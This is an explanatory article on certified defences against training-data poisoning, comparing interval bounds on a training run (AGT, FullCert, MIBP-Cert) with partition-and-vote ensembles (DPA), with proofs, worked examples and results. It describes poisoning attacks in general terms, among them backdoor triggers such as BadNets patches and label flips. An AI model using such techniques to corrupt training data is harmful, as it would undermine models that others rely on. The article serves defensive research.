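# Certified defences against data poisoning: bounding the training run versus partitioning the data and voting

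## What a certificate against data poisoning says

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which take an input such as an image or an email and return a label. A classifier's predictions depend on its weights, a long list of numbers that a training algorithm adjusts in small steps until the model reproduces the labels of a large set of examples. Anyone who can add examples to that set or alter existing ones can influence every weight, and so every later prediction, without modifying the finished model directly.

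Attackers often have the opportunity to poison training data, because developers gather it from the web and from users in quantities too large to check by hand. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, cite an experiment in which poisoning just 1% of the training data was enough to make models misclassify chosen examples.

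A poisoning certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same for every training set an attacker could produce within a stated budget. The two main ways to build one are to bound everything a training run could produce under attack, or to train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote.

### What attackers want

An untargeted attack lowers a model's overall accuracy and may make the model useless. NIST describes one in which attackers produced spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on that spam blocked more legitimate messages.

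A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons a lender's training data so that the model approves his loan. The model's overall accuracy would barely change.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The best-known example, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, points out that a backdoor attacker alters the training data and later adds the trigger to the test input. A proof about how a clean image is classified therefore does not establish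 how the same image is classified with the patch added.

### The definition, the radius and the accuracy

Write $L$ for the training algorithm, $T$ for the training set, and $L(T)(x)$ for the label that the trained model gives to an input $x$. Let $d(T,T')$ be the number of changes that separate two training sets. A pointwise certificate of size $r$ for $x$ is a proof that

$$L(T')(x) = L(T)(x) \quad \text{for every } T' \text{ with } d(T,T') \le r.$$

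*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) uses essentially this definition, but allows any set of neighbouring datasets. The threat model specifies exactly what the attacker may do, including what counts as one change. "Pointwise" means that the proof concerns a single input.

The formula does not include the attacker's skill or purpose. It covers every training set within the distance, including the one that an attacker with full knowledge of the data and the algorithm would pick. This breadth also makes it hard to prove. The obvious method is to retrain on every possible $T'$ and compare the answers. Drews and colleagues calculate that this takes $\binom{13}{2} + 13 + 1 = 92$ training runs for a toy set of 13 examples with up to two removed, and about $10^{23}$ for 1,000 examples with up to ten removed, so any usable method has to analyse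 whole families of training sets at once.

The certified radius of an input is the largest $r$ for which a method supplies the proof. An attacker who wants to change that prediction needs at least $r+1$ changes, and possibly many more. Certified accuracy sums this up over a test set: for a budget $r$, it is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least $r$. With $m$ test inputs $x_i$, true labels $y_i$ and certified radii $R(x_i)$,

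$$\text{certified accuracy}(r) = \frac{1}{m}\,\bigl|\{\, i : L(T)(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ R(x_i) \ge r \,\}\bigr|.$$

Here is an invented example with five test inputs.

| Input | Prediction | Certified radius | Counts at budget 0 | Counts at budget 1 | Counts at budget 3 | Counts at budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | correct | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
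| C | correct | 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| D | correct | 0 | yes | no | no | no |
| E | wrong | 4 | no | no | no | no |
| **Certified accuracy** | | | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

At budget 0, certified accuracy is ordinary accuracy. Input E never counts, however large its radius, because the model gets it wrong even at budget 0. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) also reports the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%, called median certified robustness. In the table, certified accuracy falls from 60% at budget 1 to 40% at budget 2, so the method certifies at least half of the inputs against one change but not against two.

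Certified accuracy is conservative because it is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget separately against each test input. At budget 3, the table has no proof for C or D. Perhaps one poisoned training set would flip C and another would flip D, but no single set would flip both. A real attacker has to choose one set. A and B keep their correct labels under any set within the budget, so the model's accuracy is at least 40% and may be higher.

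Some earlier guarantees, which Levine and Feizi call distributional, instead bound average accuracy on test data, assuming that the test data and the clean training data come from the same source. That might be enough for a lender, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether poisoning could have changed the decision on one particular loan.

### How strong the proof is

A method is sound if every certificate it issues is true, and complete if it also finds a certificate whenever one exists. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms this way and aims only for soundness, as most work in the field does, because completeness takes too much computation. A failed proof is therefore ambiguous. Input D in the table has radius 0, which under a sound but incomplete method could mean either that one poisoned example can flip its prediction or that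 the method's estimates were too coarse to show that none can.

Complete certification of gradient-trained models arrived only recently, and on a very small scale. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as the constraints of a single optimisation problem. Any solution to that problem is a working attack. The solver also keeps an upper limit on how much damage any attack could do, and once the best attack and the limit meet, the answer is exact. For a linear model with 100 training points, the solver closed the gap within an hour only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. With more flips the limit was still a valid certificate, though no longer an exact one. On the same small problems, earlier incomplete methods certified 0% of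 the test inputs. Such a bound is vacuous: true, and so loose that it rules nothing out. (The paper attributes this to datasets smaller than those for which the earlier methods had shown results.)

Certificates also differ in how they treat chance. Training usually starts from random weights and reads the examples in random order. A deterministic certificate fixes these choices in advance. *Abstract Gradient Training* assumes that the initial weights, the data order and settings such as the step size are the same with and without the attack, and Levine and Feizi sort their examples and set the random seed. The resulting guarantee is certain, but it applies only to that training procedure with those fixed choices. A probabilistic certificate comes from methods that train on randomly drawn or randomly altered copies of the data. Training on every possible copy is infeasible, so the defender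 uses a finite number of models to estimate how often each label would win, and the certificate carries a small chance that the estimate is wrong. Levine and Feizi note that, for one such method, this chance falls to zero only as the number of trained models goes to infinity.

Most defences against poisoning offer no proof of either kind. A defender may discard outliers before training, assuming that poisoned examples look unlike the rest, and test the filter against the attacks known at the time. The filter works until someone designs a better attack. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reports one such case. NIST reports that two filters meant to catch backdoors failed on malware classifiers when the poisoned files carried correct labels. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues call this pattern an "arms race". Against a certified defence, a new attack can succeed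 only by making more changes than the proof covers, or changes of a kind that the threat model leaves out. Empirical filters may still be worth running alongside a certified defence, because according to NIST they work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, which is when the changes are most likely to exceed what the certificate covers.

### When the data may already be poisoned

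So far $T$ has stood for a clean training set that somebody might attack. Often, though, the defender's data may already contain poison. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) describes a developer who collects examples from sources that may be malicious, is confident that at most $n$ of the examples are bad, and wants to use the model anyway.

The definition also applies when the training set $T$ has already been poisoned. Let $C$ be the clean set, which the defender never sees, and suppose that the attacker made at most $r$ changes to turn $C$ into $T$. Then $d(T,C) \le r$, so $C$ is one of the sets $T'$ that a certificate of size $r$ covers. If the defender computes such a certificate from $T$, then $L(C)(x) = L(T)(x)$, so the prediction on $x$ is the same as if the model had been trained on $C$. The defender does not need to know which examples are bad.

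Drews and colleagues consider an attacker who may have contributed ten points to $T$. The proof must therefore cover every way of removing ten points from $T$, because removing the attacker's points gives $C$. A proof about adding more points to $T$ would not cover $C$. The argument also depends on the budget $n$ being right, which no calculation on $T$ can confirm. The developer needs some outside reason to trust $n$, such as knowing how many contributors went unvetted.

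Even then, the certificate does not show that the prediction is correct. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a learner that ignores its training data and answers "negative" to everything. Poison cannot change its answers, so it can be certified for any budget, yet it is wrong about every positive example. Input E in the table is a milder case. The paper proposes a stronger guarantee, in which the learner returns a label together with a fraction $\eta$, and the label is correct provided that the attacker has corrupted at most that fraction of the data. The proof also assumes that the true rule linking inputs to labels belongs to a class of rules fixed beforehand. That assumption may be acceptable for a linear rule in a textbook problem, but it is much harder to defend for photographs or loan decisions. The certificates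 compared here guarantee only that poisoning within the budget will not change the prediction.

### Two ways to get the proof

One of the two strategies relies on interval arithmetic, a way to calculate with quantities known only to lie between two limits. To add two intervals, add the lower ends and add the upper ends. To multiply them, take all four products of the ends and keep the smallest and the largest. For $[-1, 2] \times [3, 4]$ the products are $-3$, $-4$, $6$ and $8$, so

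$$[-1, 2] \times [3, 4] = [-4, 8].$$

Suppose a model has a single weight somewhere in $[-1, 2]$, its input lies in $[3, 4]$, and it answers "yes" when their product is positive. The product lies in $[-4, 8]$, which includes values on both sides of zero, so there is no certificate. If the weight were confined to $[1, 2]$, the product would lie in $[3, 8]$ and the answer would always be "yes".

The results are always sound, but they can be wider than the true range. If $w$ lies in $[-1, 2]$, then $w - w$ is zero, yet the rule for subtraction gives $[-3, 3]$ because it allows the two occurrences of $w$ to take different values. Training a neural network takes a great many such operations, and the excess width can build up from one to the next.

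Bounding the training run means applying this arithmetic to learning itself. Before training begins, every weight is a known number. At each step, some examples may be poisoned, so the exact adjustment is uncertain. The method therefore computes lower and upper bounds on each weight that cover every adjustment the attacker could cause. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues call their version Abstract Gradient Training, or AGT. After training, the bounds give a parameter interval for each weight, and together these intervals enclose every model the attacker could have produced. If all these models give $x$ the same label, the certificate follows. This is a white-box certificate, meaning that it depends on an analysis of how the model was trained, and the defender ends up with one ordinary model.

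Splitting the data and voting changes the learning procedure to make the proof short. In Deep Partition Aggregation, or DPA, Levine and Feizi assign each training example to one of many parts, using a rule that depends only on the example itself. They train a separate base model on each part and return the label that gets the most votes. An example that the attacker inserts or deletes alters only one part, so it changes at most one base model and one vote. If the winning label leads by a wide enough margin, a few poisoned examples cannot overturn it, whatever they contain and however the affected base models behave. The certificate is black-box, meaning that the defender computes it from the vote counts without analysing the training runs.

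## The case for bounding the training run

A defender who bounds the training run can keep the existing model and training procedure. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues point out that a voting ensemble may have to train and store thousands of models and run all of them for every prediction. Each model also needs enough data to learn from, so the ensemble could need thousands of times more data than a single classifier. They estimate that the simplest form of their bounding method, AGT, takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training and prediction, for one model trained on all the data.

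The analysis also applies directly to the model the defender plans to deploy. A hospital that has chosen a particular network wants to know how much poisoned scans could have changed it, and a certificate for an ensemble does not bound that change. AGT works for any model trained by gradient descent or a common variant such as Adam. A defender can also use it to measure how much protection another defence provides.

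One set of parameter intervals can be used to bound the average error on a test set, certify individual predictions, and certify predictions on inputs that carry a trigger. This works for models that output numbers as well as those that output labels. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues also use the intervals to work out how a prediction could change if some people withdrew their data.

All of this rests on one inequality. Write $\theta(T')$ for the weights that result from training on a poisoned set $T'$, and let $J$ measure the attacker's success, for instance the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong. If the interval $[\theta^L, \theta^U]$ contains $\theta(T')$ for every $T'$ that the threat model allows, then

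$$\max_{T'} J\bigl(\theta(T')\bigr) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in [\theta^L,\, \theta^U]} J(\theta).$$

The best possible attack produces a weight vector inside the interval, so the worst vector in the interval is at least as bad. Nobody can search all the poisoned datasets on the left-hand side, but researchers who study test-time attacks already had efficient ways to bound the right-hand side. The remaining task is to find the interval.

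### One training step under attack

A neural network works in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple function, which in these experiments is ReLU: it replaces negative numbers with zero. During training, the network processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss measures its error on them. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, and the weight then moves a small step the other way. With step size $\alpha$ and $b$ examples in the batch, whose gradients are $g_1, \dots, g_b$, the update is

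$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \alpha\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i.$$

AGT carries out this ordinary training and, next to it, an interval version of every calculation.

The interval version begins with the forward pass, which computes the network's outputs for an example. Each weight becomes an interval. If the attacker may change features by up to $\epsilon$, each input value $x$ becomes $[x-\epsilon, x+\epsilon]$. Interval multiplication and addition then bound a layer's outputs before the ReLU. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of each range is enough.

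AGT can also use CROWN, an algorithm from research on test-time attacks. CROWN encloses each neuron's response between two straight lines and traces those lines back to the input, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons that plain intervals lose. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues adapted it to uncertain weights. If an interval spans zero, the choice of line is undetermined, so the algorithm uses a constant instead. CROWN tended to give tighter bounds for deeper networks, and plain intervals sometimes did better for shallow, wide ones, so AGT computes both and keeps the tighter bound.

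The backward pass computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the outputs back to each weight. It starts with the derivative of the loss. For squared error, this is twice the difference between output and label, so intervals for the output and label give an interval for the derivative. Any change the attacker makes to the label enters the calculation at this step. The derivative of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. When the sign of the input is uncertain, AGT uses the interval $[0, 1]$. Interval multiplication through the layers then gives lower and upper bounds on each example's gradient with respect to every weight.

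The next task is to combine the examples without assuming that all of them are poisoned. For a given weight, let $u_i$ be the upper bound on example $i$'s gradient if that example is clean. It still allows for weights that earlier poison has shifted. Let $\tilde u_i$ be the upper bound if the attacker may also alter example $i$. The difference $\tilde u_i - u_i$ is the most that poisoning this example can add to the bound. With at most $n$ poisoned examples in the batch, the average gradient cannot exceed

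$$\Delta^U = \frac{1}{b}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{b} u_i \;+\; \text{the sum of the } n \text{ largest values of } \tilde u_i - u_i\Bigr).$$

A matching formula gives the lower bound $\Delta^L$. (The budget $n$ here applies to each batch.)

AGT repeats this sum separately for each weight, which keeps the computation fast but makes the bound looser. Suppose a batch has three examples and the attacker can poison only one. Poisoning the first, second or third example could add 5, 1 or 1 respectively to the first weight's gradient, and 1, 1 or 5 to the second's. AGT allows for an extra 5 in both gradients, although an attacker would have to poison both the first and third examples to achieve that, which exceeds the budget.

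The step ends with the interval update,

$$\theta^L \leftarrow \theta^L - \alpha\,\Delta^U, \qquad \theta^U \leftarrow \theta^U - \alpha\,\Delta^L,$$

which pairs the smallest old weight with the largest gradient, and the largest old weight with the smallest gradient. Before training, the interval is a single point. If it contains every reachable weight vector before a step, it also does so afterwards, and by induction it still does when training ends. To certify a test input, AGT runs one more interval forward pass and checks that the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class. For a backdoor, the input varies as well, over every version of it that the trigger could produce.

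So far the attacker has made limited changes to existing examples. Someone who can insert arbitrary examples could choose feature values so large that no finite interval would contain the resulting gradient. AGT then needs a change to the training itself: clipping, which cuts off every entry of every example's gradient at $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. An inserted example can now add at most $\kappa$ to the sum for any weight. To cover the replacement of $n$ examples, AGT leaves out the $n$ smallest upper bounds and adds the maximum for each newcomer:

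$$\Delta^U = \frac{1}{b}\Bigl(\text{the sum of the } b-n \text{ largest } u_i \;+\; n\kappa\Bigr).$$

The resulting guarantee covers only a model trained with the same clipping. Clipping is already common in privacy-preserving training, but a defender who doesn't already use it would have to change the training procedure to get the guarantee. The choice of clipping threshold $\kappa$ also involves a trade-off between certified accuracy and ordinary accuracy.

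### Why the intervals grow

The interval update loses information at every step, even for a model with a single weight. Let $f(x) = \theta x$ with loss $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$, and train it on four points that all have $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. Every batch contains all four, the step size is 0.5 and training starts at $\theta = 0$. The attacker may move one label per batch by up to 1, so the average label $\bar y$ can be anything from 0.75 to 1.25. Each point's gradient is $\theta - y$, and the update is

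$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - 0.5\,(\theta - \bar y) \;=\; 0.5\,\theta + 0.5\,\bar y.$$

The form on the right gives the range of weights an attacker can reach. Each step halves the width $w$ of the old range and adds 0.25 for the new poison, so $w \to 0.5w + 0.25$. AGT uses the form in the middle, where $\theta$ appears twice. The gradient interval has width $w + 0.5$. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the new width is $w + 0.5(w + 0.5)$, or $1.5w + 0.25$.

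| Step | Weights an attacker can reach | Width | AGT interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.563 to 0.938 | 0.375 | 0.438 to 1.063 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.656 to 1.094 | 0.4375 | 0.281 to 1.469 | 1.1875 |
| 10 | 0.749 to 1.249 | 0.4995 | −13.17 to 15.17 | 28.3 |

The true width never exceeds 0.5, because a weight that poison has pushed too high gets a larger gradient, which pulls it back down. The interval update treats the two occurrences of $\theta$ as independent, as in the earlier example of $w - w$. It computes the lower bound by subtracting the gradient at the highest old weight from the lowest old weight, so the correction that pulls weights back widens the bounds.

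The extra width prevents AGT from certifying some answers that are secure against the attacker. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the input $x = 1$ when its output exceeds 0.5. From the second step on, no attacker within the budget can change that answer, but AGT cannot certify it after any number of steps because its interval always includes values below 0.5.

In this example, one can rearrange the update by hand so that $\theta$ appears only once. Nobody can do that for a neural network, where each gradient depends on the weights through several layers. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), which appeared in the same month as the first AGT paper and also trains with intervals, shows that the growth is general. After each update, an interval's radius equals its old radius plus the step size times the radius of the gradient, so it can never shrink.

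They also analyse when such training stops converging. Ordinary gradient descent makes progress because the gradient shows on which side of the optimum a weight lies. Once the weight's interval overlaps the range of possible optima, the true weight could be on either side of the optimum, and the usual proof of convergence fails. In the example, the possible optima run from 0.75 to 1.25, and the AGT interval reaches that range at the second step.

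FullCert allows the attacker to change every training example and the test input, provided that no feature moves by more than $\epsilon$, whereas AGT limits how many examples the attacker can change. On Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interleaved half circles, networks trained from scratch reached about 75% certified accuracy with $\epsilon = 0.001$. On images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, certified accuracy was 60% with $\epsilon = 0.0001$, compared with about 50% for guessing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, roughly 40 times the change certified for the digits.

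Larger perturbations also made the results vary more between random starts. Over ten starts on Two-Moons, a smaller network averaged 83.9% certified accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.0001$, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the average was 71.5% and the standard deviation 11.2 points, and at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the average fell to 36.7%. Lorenz and colleagues report that some runs with large perturbations failed to converge, probably for the reasons in their analysis.

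They also caution that their proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the underlying library, PyTorch, rounds its results without ensuring that the bounds stay strictly valid. They expect the effect to be negligible, as do the developers of earlier certification tools built the same way.

### Household power, retinal scans and steering

The AGT experiments used larger datasets and, in most cases, attackers who could alter only part of each batch. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons to predict a number from about two million records of household electricity use. Training took one pass through the data in batches of 10,000, or about 200 steps. The bounds on test error loosened as the attacker could poison more examples, up to the whole batch, or make larger changes to features or labels.

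They then fixed the attack and varied the training. The attacker could change the features of 100 examples per batch by up to 0.01 but could not change their labels. Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds. Larger batches tightened the bounds because the 100 poisoned examples were averaged with more clean ones. A larger step size made the model learn faster, but the bounds also deteriorated faster.

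The AGT experiments included attacks on this kind of model, to test how much of the interval an attacker could really use. Each attack altered 2,000 examples per batch to push selected weights in chosen directions. The poisoned runs stayed close to the clean one, while the AGT intervals covered a larger region. Some of that gap must come from the interval arithmetic, but the attacks were simple heuristics, and a better one might have moved the weights further.

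The most detailed test used OCTMNIST, a collection of about 97,000 retinal scans, which the researchers sorted into normal and abnormal. They chose a realistic attack scenario, in which a developer with a working classifier receives scans of drusen, a condition the classifier has never seen, from a source that may be compromised. The researchers trained a small image network without the drusen scans, then fine-tuned it by continuing training on new data and updating only the final dense layer. Each batch held 6,000 images, 3,000 of them drusen. The certificates therefore cover poison in the fine-tuning data and hold only if the original training data was clean.

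If the certified accuracy after fine-tuning falls below the original classifier's accuracy, the proof does not rule out that the developer would have done better to ignore the new scans. With label flips alone, this happened at about 600 flips per batch, or 20% of the drusen images. (An appendix gives the share of new images as 30% of each batch, which would make 600 flips a third of them.) It also happened when the attacker instead changed pixels by up to 0.02 in about 500 images. Removing the limit on the size of the changes weakened the bounds further.

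An actual attack on the labels supports the first of these results. When the researchers randomly marked some of the drusen scans as healthy, the model's accuracy dropped significantly but stayed within the certified limits. At least part of the certified loss therefore reflects a real danger.

The backdoor results were much weaker. The attacker could change pixels by the same $\epsilon$ in training and at test time. Even without any poison, a test-time change of 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%, which is useless when there are only two classes. Most of that drop comes from the model's sensitivity to altered test images. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues note that tighter methods for the final check could improve certified accuracy.

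The last experiment used PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. After training it on five driving videos, the researchers fine-tuned its dense layers on a sixth, filmed in difficult light, and assumed that some of the labels, which are recorded steering angles, were false. Fine-tuning reduced the error on the new video. The bound on that error rose with the number of poisoned labels, at a rate that depended strongly on how much each label could be altered. One illustration shows the certified range of steering angles when 300 labels per batch could each be off by 0.01. A range suits this task better than a yes-or-no certificate because a small change in steering angle may be harmless.

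Sosnin, Müller and colleagues say that AGT typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. Their timings are more mixed:

| Dataset | AGT, seconds per step | Ordinary training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household power | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| OCTMNIST | 0.96 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| PilotNet | 53 | 42 | 1.3 |

Even the slowest of these takes little compute compared with training hundreds of models, but a fair comparison also has to count how much poisoned data each method can certify against.

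### Tighter bounds from exact optimisation

An optimisation program can keep the dependence between quantities that interval arithmetic loses. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, a method that first circulated as BiCert, illustrate this with a tiny network. Its two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, lie between 0 and 2, and its output is

$$-\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

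The output's true range is $[-4, 0]$, but interval bounds give $[-4, 2]$ because they bound the two terms separately, the first by $[-4, 0]$ and the second by $[0, 2]$. The second term reaches 2 only when $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, and then the first term is $-2$.

MIBP-Cert writes each training step as a set of constraints covering the attacker's changes to the data, the forward and backward passes, and the weight update. Binary variables represent whether each ReLU is on, which makes the optimisation program mixed-integer, and products of two unknowns make it bilinear. A solver then finds the smallest and largest values each weight can take after the step. The method carries only these two numbers per weight into the next step.

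For the model with one weight, this recovers the true widths of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, because the program treats both occurrences of $\theta$ as the same number. Bounds can now shrink from one step to the next. With many weights, some slack returns between steps, because separate intervals cannot record that an attack that raises one weight may necessarily lower another.

The gain appears where intervals struggle. On Two-Moons the three methods were nearly equal for very small changes, and MIBP-Cert pulled ahead at $\epsilon = 0.01$:

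| Certified accuracy on Two-Moons | $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | $\epsilon = 0.001$ | $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGT | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| FullCert | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

It also did better than FullCert on a standard breast cancer dataset, scoring 94% against 83% at $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 51% against 38% at $\epsilon = 0.01$.

Its other contribution is a more flexible threat model, since any rule that fits into the constraints will do. Lorenz and colleagues took a health survey of 714 adults over 50, some of whom had declined to answer questions about their mental health. They let each missing answer take any valid value and found that 98.6% of the test predictions could not change. When they assumed instead that people might have reported their mental health as one grade better than it was, 91.5% of predictions were still certain. There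 is no attacker in either case, and the certificate simply shows which predictions depend on doubtful data. (The underlying model was right only 56.3% of the time, so many of those stable predictions were wrong.)

The drawback is the amount of computation required. A network with $m$ weights requires solving $2m$ optimisation problems at every step, each of which can take exponential time in the worst case. For a network with 11 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and one output, that is 1,302 problems per step. In the first two steps on a small test problem, the solver explored 4 branches with batches of 10 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, but 174,552 with batches of 100 and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

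Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues put the entire training run into a single program. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker has poisoned it, and the same choice applies to every weight and every step. This removes the slack in AGT from picking the $n$ worst examples separately for each weight, and the slack between steps in MIBP-Cert. But the program needs a variable for each neuron, for each example in a batch, at each step, which would mean about 100 million variables for the household power experiment.

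They therefore describe several compromises. One lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values and replaces each product of unknowns with straight-line bounds. This gives a linear program, which is far easier to solve, but it allows an attacker to half-poison twice as many examples. Another optimises over a sliding window of recent steps and ignores older dependencies. All of these remain sound but lose some precision. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues later solved exact programs with 100 training points, which indicates the scale the full version can currently handle.

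### Where the bounds stay useful

AGT's intervals are valid for any architecture and training schedule, but they are often too wide to certify anything, as its developers acknowledge. Depth is one cause, since interval and CROWN bounds tend to weaken exponentially as layers are added. FullCert's certified accuracy on Two-Moons rose from 71.5% with ten neurons per layer to 79% with thirty, then fell to 63% with forty. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the fall to looser bounds in larger models, but random initialisation alone changed the results by about 11 points at the same $\epsilon$, so the pattern may be partly noise.

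Long training is a problem for the reason the one-weight model showed, and small batches are a problem because a fixed number of poisons makes up a larger share of each one. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues say that a non-vacuous guarantee often requires larger batches or fewer epochs (passes through the data) than usual. On MNIST, they used all 60,000 training images in every batch and trained for three epochs, which amounts to three steps. Even then, AGT did not outperform DPA at any number of label flips.

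Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification with many classes, turns the scores of all the classes into probabilities, so uncertainty about one score spreads to every probability. Intervals bound this spread poorly, and guarantees for multi-class problems are weaker than those for regression or a two-way choice. The exact programs do not yet solve this problem, because they can represent the squared error and a simpler classification loss called the hinge loss, but can only approximate cross-entropy.

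These limits weaken the opening argument. AGT can analyse an existing training procedure without changing it, but the bound will probably be vacuous for a deep network trained in small batches over many epochs. A defender who wants a useful bound may have to choose a smaller network, a shorter run, larger batches or a different loss. Fine-tuning the last layers of a trusted model avoids much of this trouble, since few layers change and the run can be short. The OCTMNIST and PilotNet experiments both used this kind of fine-tuning.

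## The case for splitting the data and voting

Interval bounds tend to loosen with every layer and every training step. The proof behind a vote avoids this problem because it depends only on how many models an attacker can reach. In DPA, a poisoned example reaches only one model and so changes at most one vote, whether the models are decision trees or deep networks and however long they train. A developer can therefore switch to a better learning algorithm without changing the proof, and if the new models agree more often, the certificates get larger.

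Levine and Feizi designed DPA for an attacker who inserts or deletes arbitrary examples. DPA can handle an inserted image with any pixels and any label without the gradient clipping that AGT needs. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

### The theorem and its proof

DPA uses a fixed function $h$ to map each training example to a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by $k$ determines which of the $k$ parts the example goes into, and each base model trains on one part. For a test input $x$, let $n_c$ be the number of base models that vote for class $c$. DPA predicts the class with the most votes and breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered class.

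Suppose that $c$ wins the vote. Levine and Feizi's theorem gives $x$ the certified radius

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\bigl(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\bigr)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ would win a tie against $c$, and 0 otherwise. The brackets $\lfloor \cdot \rfloor$ mean rounding down.

To prove this, take any training set $U$ that differs from $T$ by at most $r$ insertions and deletions. Each inserted or deleted example belongs to exactly one part, so at most $r$ parts differ between $T$ and $U$. Training is deterministic, which means that a model trained on an unchanged part is the same model and casts the same vote. At most $r$ votes can therefore change. The winner loses at most $r$ of them and any rival gains at most $r$, so if $n^U$ denotes the votes after the attack,

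$$n^U_c - n^U_{c'} \;\ge\; n_c - n_{c'} - 2r \;\ge\; \mathbb{1}[c' < c].$$

The second inequality follows from the definition of $r$. Class $c$ therefore either has more votes than $c'$ or ties with it and wins the tie-break. This holds for every rival class, so the prediction is still $c$.

Suppose that 620 of 1,000 base models vote for the leading class, 210 for the runner-up and 170 for other classes. The gap is 410 votes, and each poisoned example can reduce it by two by moving one vote from the leader to the runner-up. After 205 such changes, both classes have 415 votes. If the leader wins ties, the prediction stays the same and the radius is 205. If the runner-up wins ties, the radius is $\lfloor 409/2 \rfloor = 204$. In either case, the certificate covers 102 altered examples, since each alteration counts twice.

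The formula also limits the radius any ensemble can certify. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the radius cannot exceed 500. A defender who wants a larger radius needs more models, and each model then trains on less data.

The theorem assumes that one poisoned example is always enough to change a base model's vote. In practice, a model trained on 50 images might withstand several. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses this robustness by combining white-box certificates for the base models into a certificate for the ensemble.

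### Why chance and order must play no part

The proof fails if one inserted example can move others to new parts. Suppose the developer assigns examples to parts in rotation, with the first going to part 1, the second to part 2 and so on. An attacker who inserts one example at the front shifts every later example by one part, which could change all $k$ models.

The assignment must therefore depend only on the example's content. A hash function does this, and it can be very simple. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$. An attacker who knows this rule can choose which part each poisoned image lands in. Several poisons in the same part can change only one vote, so the worst case is that every poison reaches a different model. The theorem already allows for this case, so its guarantee still holds.

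Training must be deterministic for a similar reason. If each run started from fresh random weights, a model might vote differently after retraining on a part the attacker never touched, so more than $r$ votes could change. Fixing the data order and the random seed prevents this.

Levine and Feizi use each part's number as its seed, so the models start from different weights. The proof would also work with one shared seed, but the models might then make more of the same mistakes. The ensemble was more accurate with different seeds in 12 of 16 experiments. The largest gain was from 91.6% to 93.9%, and in most cases the difference was below one percentage point.

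### Splitting only the labels

If an attacker can flip labels but not alter the images, the defender can still trust the images. SS-DPA, the semi-supervised version of DPA, lets every base model learn from all of them.

SS-DPA first trains a network on all the images, without their labels, to learn useful features. On MNIST, the network learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated. On the other datasets, it learns to recognise altered copies of the same image. This training happens once. SS-DPA then divides the labels into $k$ parts and trains a small classifier on each part, using the same features for all of them. A flipped label affects one classifier and so one vote. The formula for the radius is the same as before, but the radius is now measured in label flips.

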